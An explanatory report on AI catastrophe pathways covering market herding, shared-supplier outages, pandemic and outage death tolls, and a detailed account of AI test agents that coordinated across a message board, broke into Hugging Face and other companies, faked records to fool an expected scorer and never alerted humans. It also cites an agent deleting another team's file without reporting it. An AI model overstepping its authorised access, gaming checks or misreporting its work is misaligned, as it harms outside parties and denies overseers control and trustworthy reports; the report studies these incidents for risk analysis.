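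The replies about computing power are less convincing, though they have some merit. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Ortutay that an AI system might end up on rented or hijacked hardware, where its developer couldn't switch it off and the people paying for the hardware might not know it was there. Thickstun also overstates the need for data centres. Many open-weight models run on a single server with several specialised chips, although thousands of busy agents would need far more. That many agents would run up a bill or slow down somebody's machines, which people tend to notice.

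Lee's leash, the provider's power to cut off a dangerous capability, works only if the provider notices in time. It also weakens as open-weight models improve. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech that such models might lag the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months, and that people can breach their safeguards (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*). On that estimate, somebody could run a similar model without the provider in less than a year.

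The attack on Hugging Face is limited evidence for the warning, because the agents were in a hacking test and OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards. The case arguably shows little about products with safeguards on. But developers will keep running such tests on stronger models, so a swarm could also begin in a test.

### Agents that set one another off

Financial regulators worry that many firms could give similar jobs to AI agents that run on similar models and read the same news, and that these agents could all do the same thing at once. Economists call this herding. It is dangerous in a market because selling lowers the price, which often prompts more selling.

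A small increase in how similarly trading agents respond can make a fall in prices much larger. Suppose every 1% fall in a share price makes agents sell enough to push it down another 0.5%. That second fall causes a third of 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. In general, if each fall causes another one *r* times as large, an initial drop of 1% grows to 1/(1 − *r*)%. The total is 5% when *r* is 0.8 and 10% when it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until something outside this feedback loop interrupts it. Agents that respond alike raise *r* because more of them sell on the same signal and fewer are left to buy.

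The Flash Crash of 2010 was a loop of this kind. According to US market regulators' September 2010 report, a fund company had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures (contracts that follow the stock market). The program was designed to sell faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though genuine buyers were disappearing.

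The crash ended when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading reopened, and most shares were back near their earlier prices by about 3 p.m. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades at absurd prices, including some at a cent a share. Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US prosecutors accused of contributing to the crash with orders he never meant to fill, pleaded guilty in 2016. But most of the programs that kept the loop going were doing ordinary work.

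Regulators have warned that AI agents could recreate this problem. Breeden argued that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives also drifted from the ones their owners had set, which would be misalignment. In November 2026 her colleague Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents might also collude, and might threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers that markets need (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund had found that AI-run funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed share funds took more than a year. The AI-run funds also traded heavily during the turmoil of March 2020, which the IMF saw as a possible sign of herding.

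Most of this is reasoning about what agents might do, and the Bank of England is trying to get better evidence. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) described simulations of how herding by AI agents could make a sell-off worse. Breeden said the Bank was working on them with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, partly to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. She suggested markets might need something like a kill switch to halt trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

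Pausing trading works well for shares because hardly anyone needs to sell a share within five minutes. Pausing payments or access to bank deposits works much less well because people need the money to buy things. If a payment system is shut down for a week to contain the AI agents in it, the system has failed from its users' point of view.

Deposits may be the more worrying case. *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond. Banks lend out most of what people deposit, so even a sound bank can't repay everyone at once. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, customers used phones and laptops to request $42 billion in one day. An agent that moved its owner's savings at the first bad news about a bank would be useful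 to that owner. But if millions of people had one, a false rumour could drain a bank's deposits before its managers could deny it.

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* explains why firms might use AI agents despite the risks. Using a faster agent could be a sensible decision for each firm but leave everyone worse off, because the firm gets the benefit while the whole system bears the cost if markets become more prone to sharp moves or payment fraud increases.

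Interactions between automated programs can also disrupt communication networks. On October 20, 2025, a large part of Amazon's cloud service failed for much of the day, and customers of several British banks had trouble reaching their accounts. According to Amazon, two automated programs that maintained its address records got out of sync and together erased a record that other services needed. Neither program was an AI agent in today's sense. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers restored the record by hand.

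### One fault at a shared supplier

The Amazon failure reached banks because they shared a supplier. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many organisations fail at once because they depend on the same supplier, software or model.

The best-known recent case began on July 19, 2024, when a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that these were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that other people depend on. Ortutay reports that the outage grounded flights, knocked out some financial companies and news outlets, and disrupted hospitals and government offices. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* put the losses at about $5.4 billion. The low end of Amodei's "hundreds of billions" would be more than 35 times as much.

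CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which stopped more computers from crashing but did not fix the ones that already had. Technicians had to repair many of those by hand, and nearly all were working again within about ten days. The Flash Crash, by contrast, ended almost as soon as the exchange interrupted it. If AI agents damaged records or computers, people might likewise have to repair the damage long after switching the agents off.

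A shared supplier can make it far more likely that many banks fail at once. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, where "failing" means that customers can't use the bank. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. Now suppose that a tenth of each bank's failures come from one supplier that takes down all ten together. The chance of losing every bank in a given year is then about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, which is 10¹⁷ times as high.

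An inspector who examined the banks one by one would still find a 1% risk at each, and the average number of failures per year would still be 0.1. Because some failures now happen together, slightly fewer years would have any failures (8.7% instead of 9.6%), and a supervisor who counted the years with failures might think the system had become safer.

The example exaggerates the contrast, since real banks are never fully independent. A recession or a power cut can hit all of them. The 1 in 1,000 also assumes that no bank can manage without the supplier. But the general point holds even if the numbers are quite different. If only a hundredth of each bank's failures came from the supplier, the chance of losing all ten would still be about 1 in 10,000.

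In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the world's largest economies, published a report on how authorities monitor AI use in finance. Finadium's *FSB advises authorities on AI monitoring with indicators* lists three vulnerabilities from the report's case study of AI suppliers: criticality (whether a bank can operate without the supplier), concentration (how many of the example's ten banks use it) and substitutability (how quickly a bank could switch to another). In June 2026 the Board added that shared models and data could push firms towards the same behaviour, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. A common supplier can therefore worsen herding as well as cause outages.

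Buying from different companies may not avoid the problem. Participants in a workshop held by OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, worried about vendors' own suppliers. Two AI products with different names may run on the same model or in the same cloud, in which case a bank that keeps one as a backup for the other has less protection than it thinks.

A supplier can also become unavailable for political reasons. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A bank outside the United States that relied on those models could have lost access to them even though they were working properly.

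The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warned that AI finds software flaws so quickly that firms will have to install fixes faster and more often, which could cause disruption if they manage it badly. The concern is reasonable, since the CrowdStrike outage came from an update to a security product. Waiting is also risky, because attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw in systems that haven't installed it yet.

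### How far finance already depends on AI agents

Most of these warnings concern a future financial system. In March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, insurance or trading. Firms thought such systems were too hard to interpret and predict. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and that shoppers let agents recommend purchases but still made the payments themselves. It would have been hard to cause a collapse through AI trading or payment agents in early 2026 because those agents had so little authority.

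This is changing, though the public evidence doesn't show how fast. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that financial firms already used agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. According to The Asian Banker, JPMorgan planned to introduce agents during 2026 that run for hours without supervision. The bank's chief analytics officer thought longer-running agents were not ready because of security concerns. The Bank of England's committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, once firms decided the technology was good enough.

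The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. It also described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability, and said that firms were increasingly linked by the technologies and providers they share. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee had examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information or to each other.

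Regulators may not see the dependence building up. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board reported that reliance on outside suppliers and correlated behaviour in markets are particularly difficult to monitor, because data are scarce and AI systems lack transparency. These are the two things a supervisor would most need to measure, the first to estimate the supplier's share in the ten-bank example and the second to estimate *r* in the market example.

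Britain has legal powers to oversee suppliers that the whole financial system depends on, but it had not used them by April 2026. Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The government expected to name the first suppliers by the end of the year.

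### Loss of control or a cyberattack?

News reports often group AI agents that escape human control with people who use AI to break into computers. In autumn 2026, unknown attackers got into the refrigeration systems of hundreds of French supermarkets and turned up the temperature, which spoiled food and started fires. One chain estimated its losses at tens of millions of euros in a day. Landymore (2026), in *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping*, cited the attack in a warning about AI taking out the financial system, but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed AI's role. Even if the attackers used AI, they intended the damage, so the attack would be misuse rather than loss of control.

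Much of the evidence offered for Amodei's warning shows that AI has become good at breaking into computers, which is one thing a runaway swarm would need, but gives no reason to think that agents will do it against their operators' wishes. Sabin's examples in support of the warning included hackers who use agents to extort companies and researchers who used AI to help build a self-spreading program. Amodei's own *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, listed cybersecurity and loss of control as separate risks that outside experts should test for.

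The practical test is whether the people running the AI system intended what it did, and whether they could promptly stop it.

| Event | Did anyone intend the harm? | Was it loss of control of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Mostly not | Only a precedent: older trading programs, which an exchange interrupted within minutes |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | No | No, a faulty update crashed the computers |
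| French supermarket attack, 2026 | Yes | No, people carried it out, with or without AI |
| The swarm Amodei fears | Not necessarily | Yes, if its developers and operators did not intend it and could not promptly stop it |

By this test, many supplier failures don't count as loss of control either. If a popular AI model goes offline and a thousand companies stop work, the model has only stopped running. A flawed update would cause loss of control if it made the model approve the wrong payments at all of those companies faster than their staff could halt or reverse them.

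Most people who study loss of control use the term to cover both AI systems with aims of their own and systems pursuing a badly chosen target. A bank whose payments have stopped is in the same position either way. Some critics count only systems with their own aims. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that OpenAI's agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed lax security. He may well be right about the cause.

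For now, financial regulators seem more worried about people misusing AI than about AI escaping human control. Breeden's "most proximate" concern was what malicious people could do with AI's hacking ability, and she discussed trading agents separately. In August the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter in which its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned the G20's finance ministers about frontier AI and singled out cyber risk. He asked financial firms to make sure they could recover from an attack and their critical suppliers could withstand one. The same preparations would help against a runaway swarm, because a bank needs much the same equipment to restore its systems from a clean copy whether people or AI damaged them.

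## Have AI systems already acted outside human control?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into a company that had no part in running their test. OpenAI, which developed the agents, took nine days to realise that they were responsible. This is the best-documented case of AI systems acting outside human control. The damage was modest, but the agents cooperated on a scale nobody had planned for, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules.

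### How the attack began

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and bring back some data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the open internet. It gave some enough computing budget to run for days.

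About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, though OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test.

Most of what is known about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. The records include the reasoning the models wrote out before acting. Claims about what an agent "believed" or "wanted" are based on that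 text, which may not capture everything that drove its behaviour.

The trouble started with tasks that no agent could solve. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents rarely gave up on a task, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something off-limits.

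On July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed signs of other agents on a shared internal service and left a message asking for ideas. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours, and about 1,200 had taken part by July 13. They exchanged files, divided work and developed rules for vetoing one another's plans. One agent sent hundreds of assignments. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run an experiment for the group.

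Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not submit the flags because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine their records and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. Instead, they spent days trying to get around the check they expected.

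This was also why the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find clues about how the scorer worked. Early on Saturday, July 11, one agent found a way in, and by that afternoon about 700 were taking part. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined.

According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, but their account makes more sense than OpenAI's, since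 many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it", while another refused to take part. In a separate case, an agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, on the grounds that it would manipulate the researcher, even though the agents were working from a server they had already broken into. None of the agents tried to alert a human, and Wijk and colleagues found at most six that considered it.

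About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning behind them was about fooling the automated scorer, with very little of it about deceiving people. But the investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

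### The harm, and how it ended

The agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to some of them, and copied private data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Many organisations build on those models, so tampering could have spread the harm much further. The agents also broke into a server rented by another company's customer and used an account at a fourth company to store files. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products.

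At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them, but don't know what it was. As far as anyone has established, nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on purpose. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

At that point, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. Its staff had detected the break-in partly with AI. When they tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking, so the staff used an open-weight model instead.

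On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tools detected agents breaking into the company's own research systems. Some of these agents ran on another internal model and had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. This break-in led staff, the next day, to evidence connecting OpenAI's agents to the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed. They shut down the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all use and training of the research model.

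OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another in May. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym and decided the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents overloaded the shared service and it went down. OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, the new agents had set up another message board.

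### What newer models can do

OpenAI's models have become much better at breaking into networks since July. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a test on the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

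A real attack would probably be harder, because the institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The lack of defenders is an important difference from July, when Hugging Face's staff shut out the last of the agents. The result is strong evidence of the models' ability, but it is no evidence that they would attack a network against their operators' wishes, because they were doing what the testers had asked.

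### How often agents cheat

Tests of cheating give a better idea of how often agents break rules without being asked to. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists cheating on tasks as a loss-of-control risk. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up storage space. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

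Deleting a file is much less serious than disabling a payment system. Such incidents are grouped under loss of control because the same habit would matter more where the stakes are higher, an idea quoted in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). There is some evidence for this: *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misalignment.

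However, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on the tracker and beat the institute's hardest network every time, so greater ability evidently doesn't have to mean more cheating. The AI Security Institute had reached a similar conclusion in July, when it tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. CyberScoop reported that the rates were unrelated to the models' capability and that the researchers thought training methods were to blame.

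Even a low rate of cheating produces many cases when companies run agents in large numbers. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, it will cheat in about 800 of every 100,000. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower, because test scenarios presumably encourage cheating more than most real tasks do.

Operators also cannot rely on asking an agent whether it cheated, or on telling it not to. The AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking tasks with increasingly strict instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one set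 of instructions.

### Did OpenAI lose control?

OpenAI clearly did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. It is harder to say whether OpenAI was unable to stop them promptly, the other half of the definition of loss of control. Its staff could have switched the agents off at any time, and they stopped the test soon after they investigated the alarm on July 19. But they couldn't use that power against an attack they didn't know about, so the effect on Hugging Face was the same as if they had lacked it.

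The attack therefore seems to count as a small, temporary loss of control. It fits deviation, the mildest of the three degrees described earlier, because the harm was limited and people could interrupt the attack. It falls well short of Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition. Some of the disagreement over whether AI has already escaped human control is about which definition to use.

People also disagree about what the attack shows about AI systems in general. On one reading, it shows fairly little. Vishal Misra, the computer scientist who blamed lax security, thinks the agents did what they were trained to do. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and separates what the models did from what the systems around them allowed.

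OpenAI similarly calls the attack an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents coincided. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models were over 100 times less likely to break into off-limits systems when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses in its products. A second AI model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

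The more worrying reading is that training which rewards high scores will produce this behaviour again, in agents that can do more damage. OpenAI's review of its own training strongly supports this reading. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that agents probed off-limits systems more often as at least one of those runs went on.

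Both sides blame training. Misra's remark is true, and that should worry people. The test's instructions allowed agents to use only the specified weakness, so if they were doing what they had been trained to do, they had learned in training to ignore instructions that stood between them and a high score. The real disagreement between the two sides is over whether better security would be enough.

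Better security would probably have prevented the July attack, and OpenAI could have prevented it by taking the June alert more seriously. But the agents got out partly by finding flaws that nobody knew about, and the December test suggests that newer models would find more. The attack also seems unlikely to be an outlier, because people often give AI agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, and companies increasingly want agents to work for days and cooperate with one another.

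In August 2026, Muncaster reported that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during the AI Security Institute's tests (*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). Stokel-Walker described the same episode as a growing problem of control (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

Developers seem able to train some of this behaviour away, which is the best evidence against the worrying reading. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and Gray Swan's results for the newest OpenAI models also suggest improvement. It's less clear how much this helps when agents work in groups. In July, a single agent found the way in and hundreds followed. If agents readily copy one another, a single rule-breaking agent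 could start an attack, even if such agents are rare. Better training could also make the others less willing to follow, but the published cheating rates don't measure that.

One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack on Hugging Face "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Dario Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet also drew on the attack. Both are predictions about agents more dangerous than the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

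### What a catastrophe would still need

To cause a catastrophe, agents would probably need to be able to keep running without their developer. In July, the agents ran programs on other companies' machines, but the models behind them stayed on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch them off. Later agents used some of what they left behind to regain administrator access, and others found the old message board and began posting on it again, but each new group existed only because OpenAI had started another run. SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?* says that a METR report published in May, before the attack, found that agents could secretly start small unauthorised operations inside AI companies, but that these would not survive a thorough investigation.

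The agents would also have to do damage that operators couldn't reverse, or couldn't reverse in time to prevent deaths. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines the agents had reached and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. It can't undo the copying of private data, but nobody's survival depended on that data. Neither company's account mentions the agents disrupting payments, phone networks or hospitals. If they had reached such systems, the harm would have depended on how quickly people could restore service, and the Hugging Face case provides little evidence about that.

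Finally, the agents would have to pursue a harmful aim across many critical systems. The July incident came closest to this condition, because hundreds of agents worked on a shared project for days and got into systems belonging to several organisations. But they were only trying to pass a test, and some stopped pursuing Hugging Face when they found nothing useful there. An aim such as securing more computing power or preventing a shutdown would be far more dangerous if it gave agents a reason to stay in control of essential services. Nobody has reported agents pursuing an aim like that on a comparable scale.

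## How many people could each pathway kill?

Pandemics have killed tens of millions of people more than once. Blackouts and phone outages have killed far fewer, from a handful to about 3,000 in Puerto Rico after a hurricane in 2017. The gap is wide because a disease keeps spreading, whereas an outage does most of its damage while it lasts. An AI-assisted pandemic looks much deadlier than a collapse of finance or communications. But nobody has measured the deaths from a months-long failure of power, phones, payments and water together, so the worst case for that pathway is mostly guesswork.

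### How deadly pandemics have been

If every infected person infects two others, a single case leads to about 1,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. The outbreak shrinks once the average infected person infects fewer than one other. That can happen because enough people have become immune, people keep away from one another, or vaccines and drugs work. The death toll is the number of people infected multiplied by the share of them who die. A disease that infected half of the world's 8 billion people and killed 1% of those would kill 40 million. If it killed 10%, it would kill 400 million, though people would presumably try much harder to avoid it.

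Grey and Segerie say the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people. The world's population was then about 1.8 billion, and the same share of today's population would be roughly 220 to 440 million. But few countries kept good death records in 1918, and historians and epidemiologists still disagree about the total. In 2018, Peter Spreeuwenberg and colleagues estimated it at only about 17 million, equivalent to some 77 million today.

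The figures for COVID-19 are much more reliable. The usual measure is excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected in the same period. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023, or about one person in 360. Countries reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths over those years. In 2021, the worst year, 17.9% more people died than expected.

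WHO's estimate has been fairly stable. Its *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) gave a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million for 2020 and 2021, and the newer percentages imply about 14 million for the same two years. The total includes both people whom the virus killed directly and people who died because hospitals were full or had postponed their treatment. So a pandemic causes some of the same indirect deaths as an outage, and the COVID-19 toll already counts them.

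As far as anyone has established, nobody designed either disease to kill. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, the researchers who think safety assessments overrate tacit knowledge, argue that a deliberate pandemic could be much worse. They and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, called the coronavirus "an unthinking adversary" and warned that in the worst case the toll of an engineered disease "might exceed that of the Black Death" (quoted in Genetic Literacy Project, *The threat of biological conflict is rising. Are we prepared?*, 2024).

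Comparisons with the Black Death give very different numbers depending on whether they use its death rate or its death toll. It killed about one in three Europeans, and a third of humanity today would be 2.7 billion people. But medieval Europe had perhaps 75 million inhabitants, so around 25 million people died there, not much more than COVID-19's toll. Past pandemics support a range from millions to a few hundred million deaths for a disease that spreads around the world. Estimates in the billions depend on what someone might be able to design, and no past cases exist to check them against. An attack could also kill far fewer people than the historical range if the disease spread poorly or health workers contained it early.

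### Why extinction is harder than mass death

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the report whose pathogen scenario still had humans carrying out the attack. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined only whether an attempt by AI to cause extinction could succeed, not how likely AI was to make one.

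The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberately heating the planet until nobody can live on it. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, because some people would probably survive even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. Extreme heating could in principle kill everyone, and the team treated it as a potential disproof of the hypothesis, but they found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

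Vermeer wrote that the team "did deem pandemics a plausible extinction threat". The report is more guarded. As quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), it says the team could not determine whether the pathogen scenario presents a likely extinction risk, and "cannot rule out the possibility".

Even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Many survivors would be in communities that had cut themselves off, and the contagion that makes a pandemic deadly can't reach people who meet nobody from outside. To cause extinction, someone, or some AI system, would have to reach those communities after society had begun to collapse.

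The report concluded that AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running once its human maintainers were gone. Today's AI systems clearly lack the last of these, since data centres need people to keep the power on. The report also found that extinction was not plausible in any of the three scenarios unless an actor was seeking it.

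These obstacles make extinction harder to cause, but they do little to prevent mass death, because most of them arise only when humanity is already close to extinction. A disease could kill 1% of humanity, 80 million people, without anyone having to hunt down survivors or keep a data centre running. According to the report, a much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to any later catastrophe.

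Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that RAND assumed an AI system would be in a hurry. It argues that AI systems in permanent control could set people against one another or trick them into building weapons, and would have "billions of years" to finish. The objection is reasonable, since time and obedient helpers would remove much of the difficulty. But it applies only if humans have already lost power permanently, which is the strict degree of loss of control, and not to a collapse of payments or phone networks that engineers eventually repair. RAND did not examine that kind of collapse, so its study can't be used to estimate how many people one would kill.

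### What outages have done

The best evidence on how many people outages kill comes from death counts in real ones. AI caused none of these outages, but the effects on people should be similar whatever the cause.

On September 18, 2025, a botched firewall update by the Australian phone company Optus and its supplier Nokia stopped many callers from reaching Triple Zero, the country's emergency number. The outage lasted 14 hours, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. The Nightly's *Optus taken to Federal Court by ACMA over deadly Triple Zero outage* (2026) reports that Optus did not know about the outage for 13 of those hours and that 75% of 605 emergency calls failed.

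Phones are supposed to switch to a rival's network when their own can't place an emergency call. An independent review found that this worked for 66 callers. For many others, the switch may have taken 40 to 60 seconds of silence, longer than most people would wait in an emergency.

Even in this small and closely investigated case, the number of deaths linked to the outage kept changing. Early reports gave four. DITRDCSA, the government department responsible for communications, gave three in an opening statement to Parliament, and police later told Optus that the number was only two. In July 2026 the communications regulator took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its duty to connect emergency calls (ACMA (2026)). It is much harder to know whether the people who died would have lived if an ambulance had come sooner than to decide whether Optus broke the law.

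The failure of the Texas power grid in February 2021 was far deadlier. A University of Houston survey found that almost 70% of people on the main grid lost power in freezing weather, for an average of 42 hours. Almost half lost water, and three-quarters had difficulty getting food (The Texas Tribune, 2021). The state's final count was 246 deaths, close to two-thirds of them from hypothermia (Svitek, 2022). Others died in traffic accidents, in fires, or from carbon monoxide, which builds up when people burn fuel indoors.

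That count is probably much too low. BuzzFeed News compared all deaths in the worst week with the number expected and estimated 702 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. Texas normally has roughly 4,000 deaths a week, so this was an increase of about a sixth. Its reporters investigated the death of an 80-year-old man who arrived for dialysis to find the clinic closed because it had no power. He went home to a cold house and died the next morning, and his death certificate mentions only his existing illnesses.

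Some of the 702 would have died from the cold even if the power had stayed on, since a freeze usually raises deaths from heart disease. But neighbouring states that had the same storm without the long power cuts had no spike in deaths, which suggests that the outages caused most of the deaths in Texas. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compared 231 Texas nursing homes that lost power or water with homes that lost neither, and found that the outages were associated with a death rate 0.13 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.03 to 0.23). Colder weather may explain some of that difference, because outages were about twice as common in homes around Dallas as in homes around Houston, which is further south and usually warmer.

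The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025 is closer to a general failure of services. It cut power to nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours and stopped or severely disrupted communications and transport. Officials confirmed eight deaths. European grid experts called it the continent's most severe blackout in over 20 years, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*.

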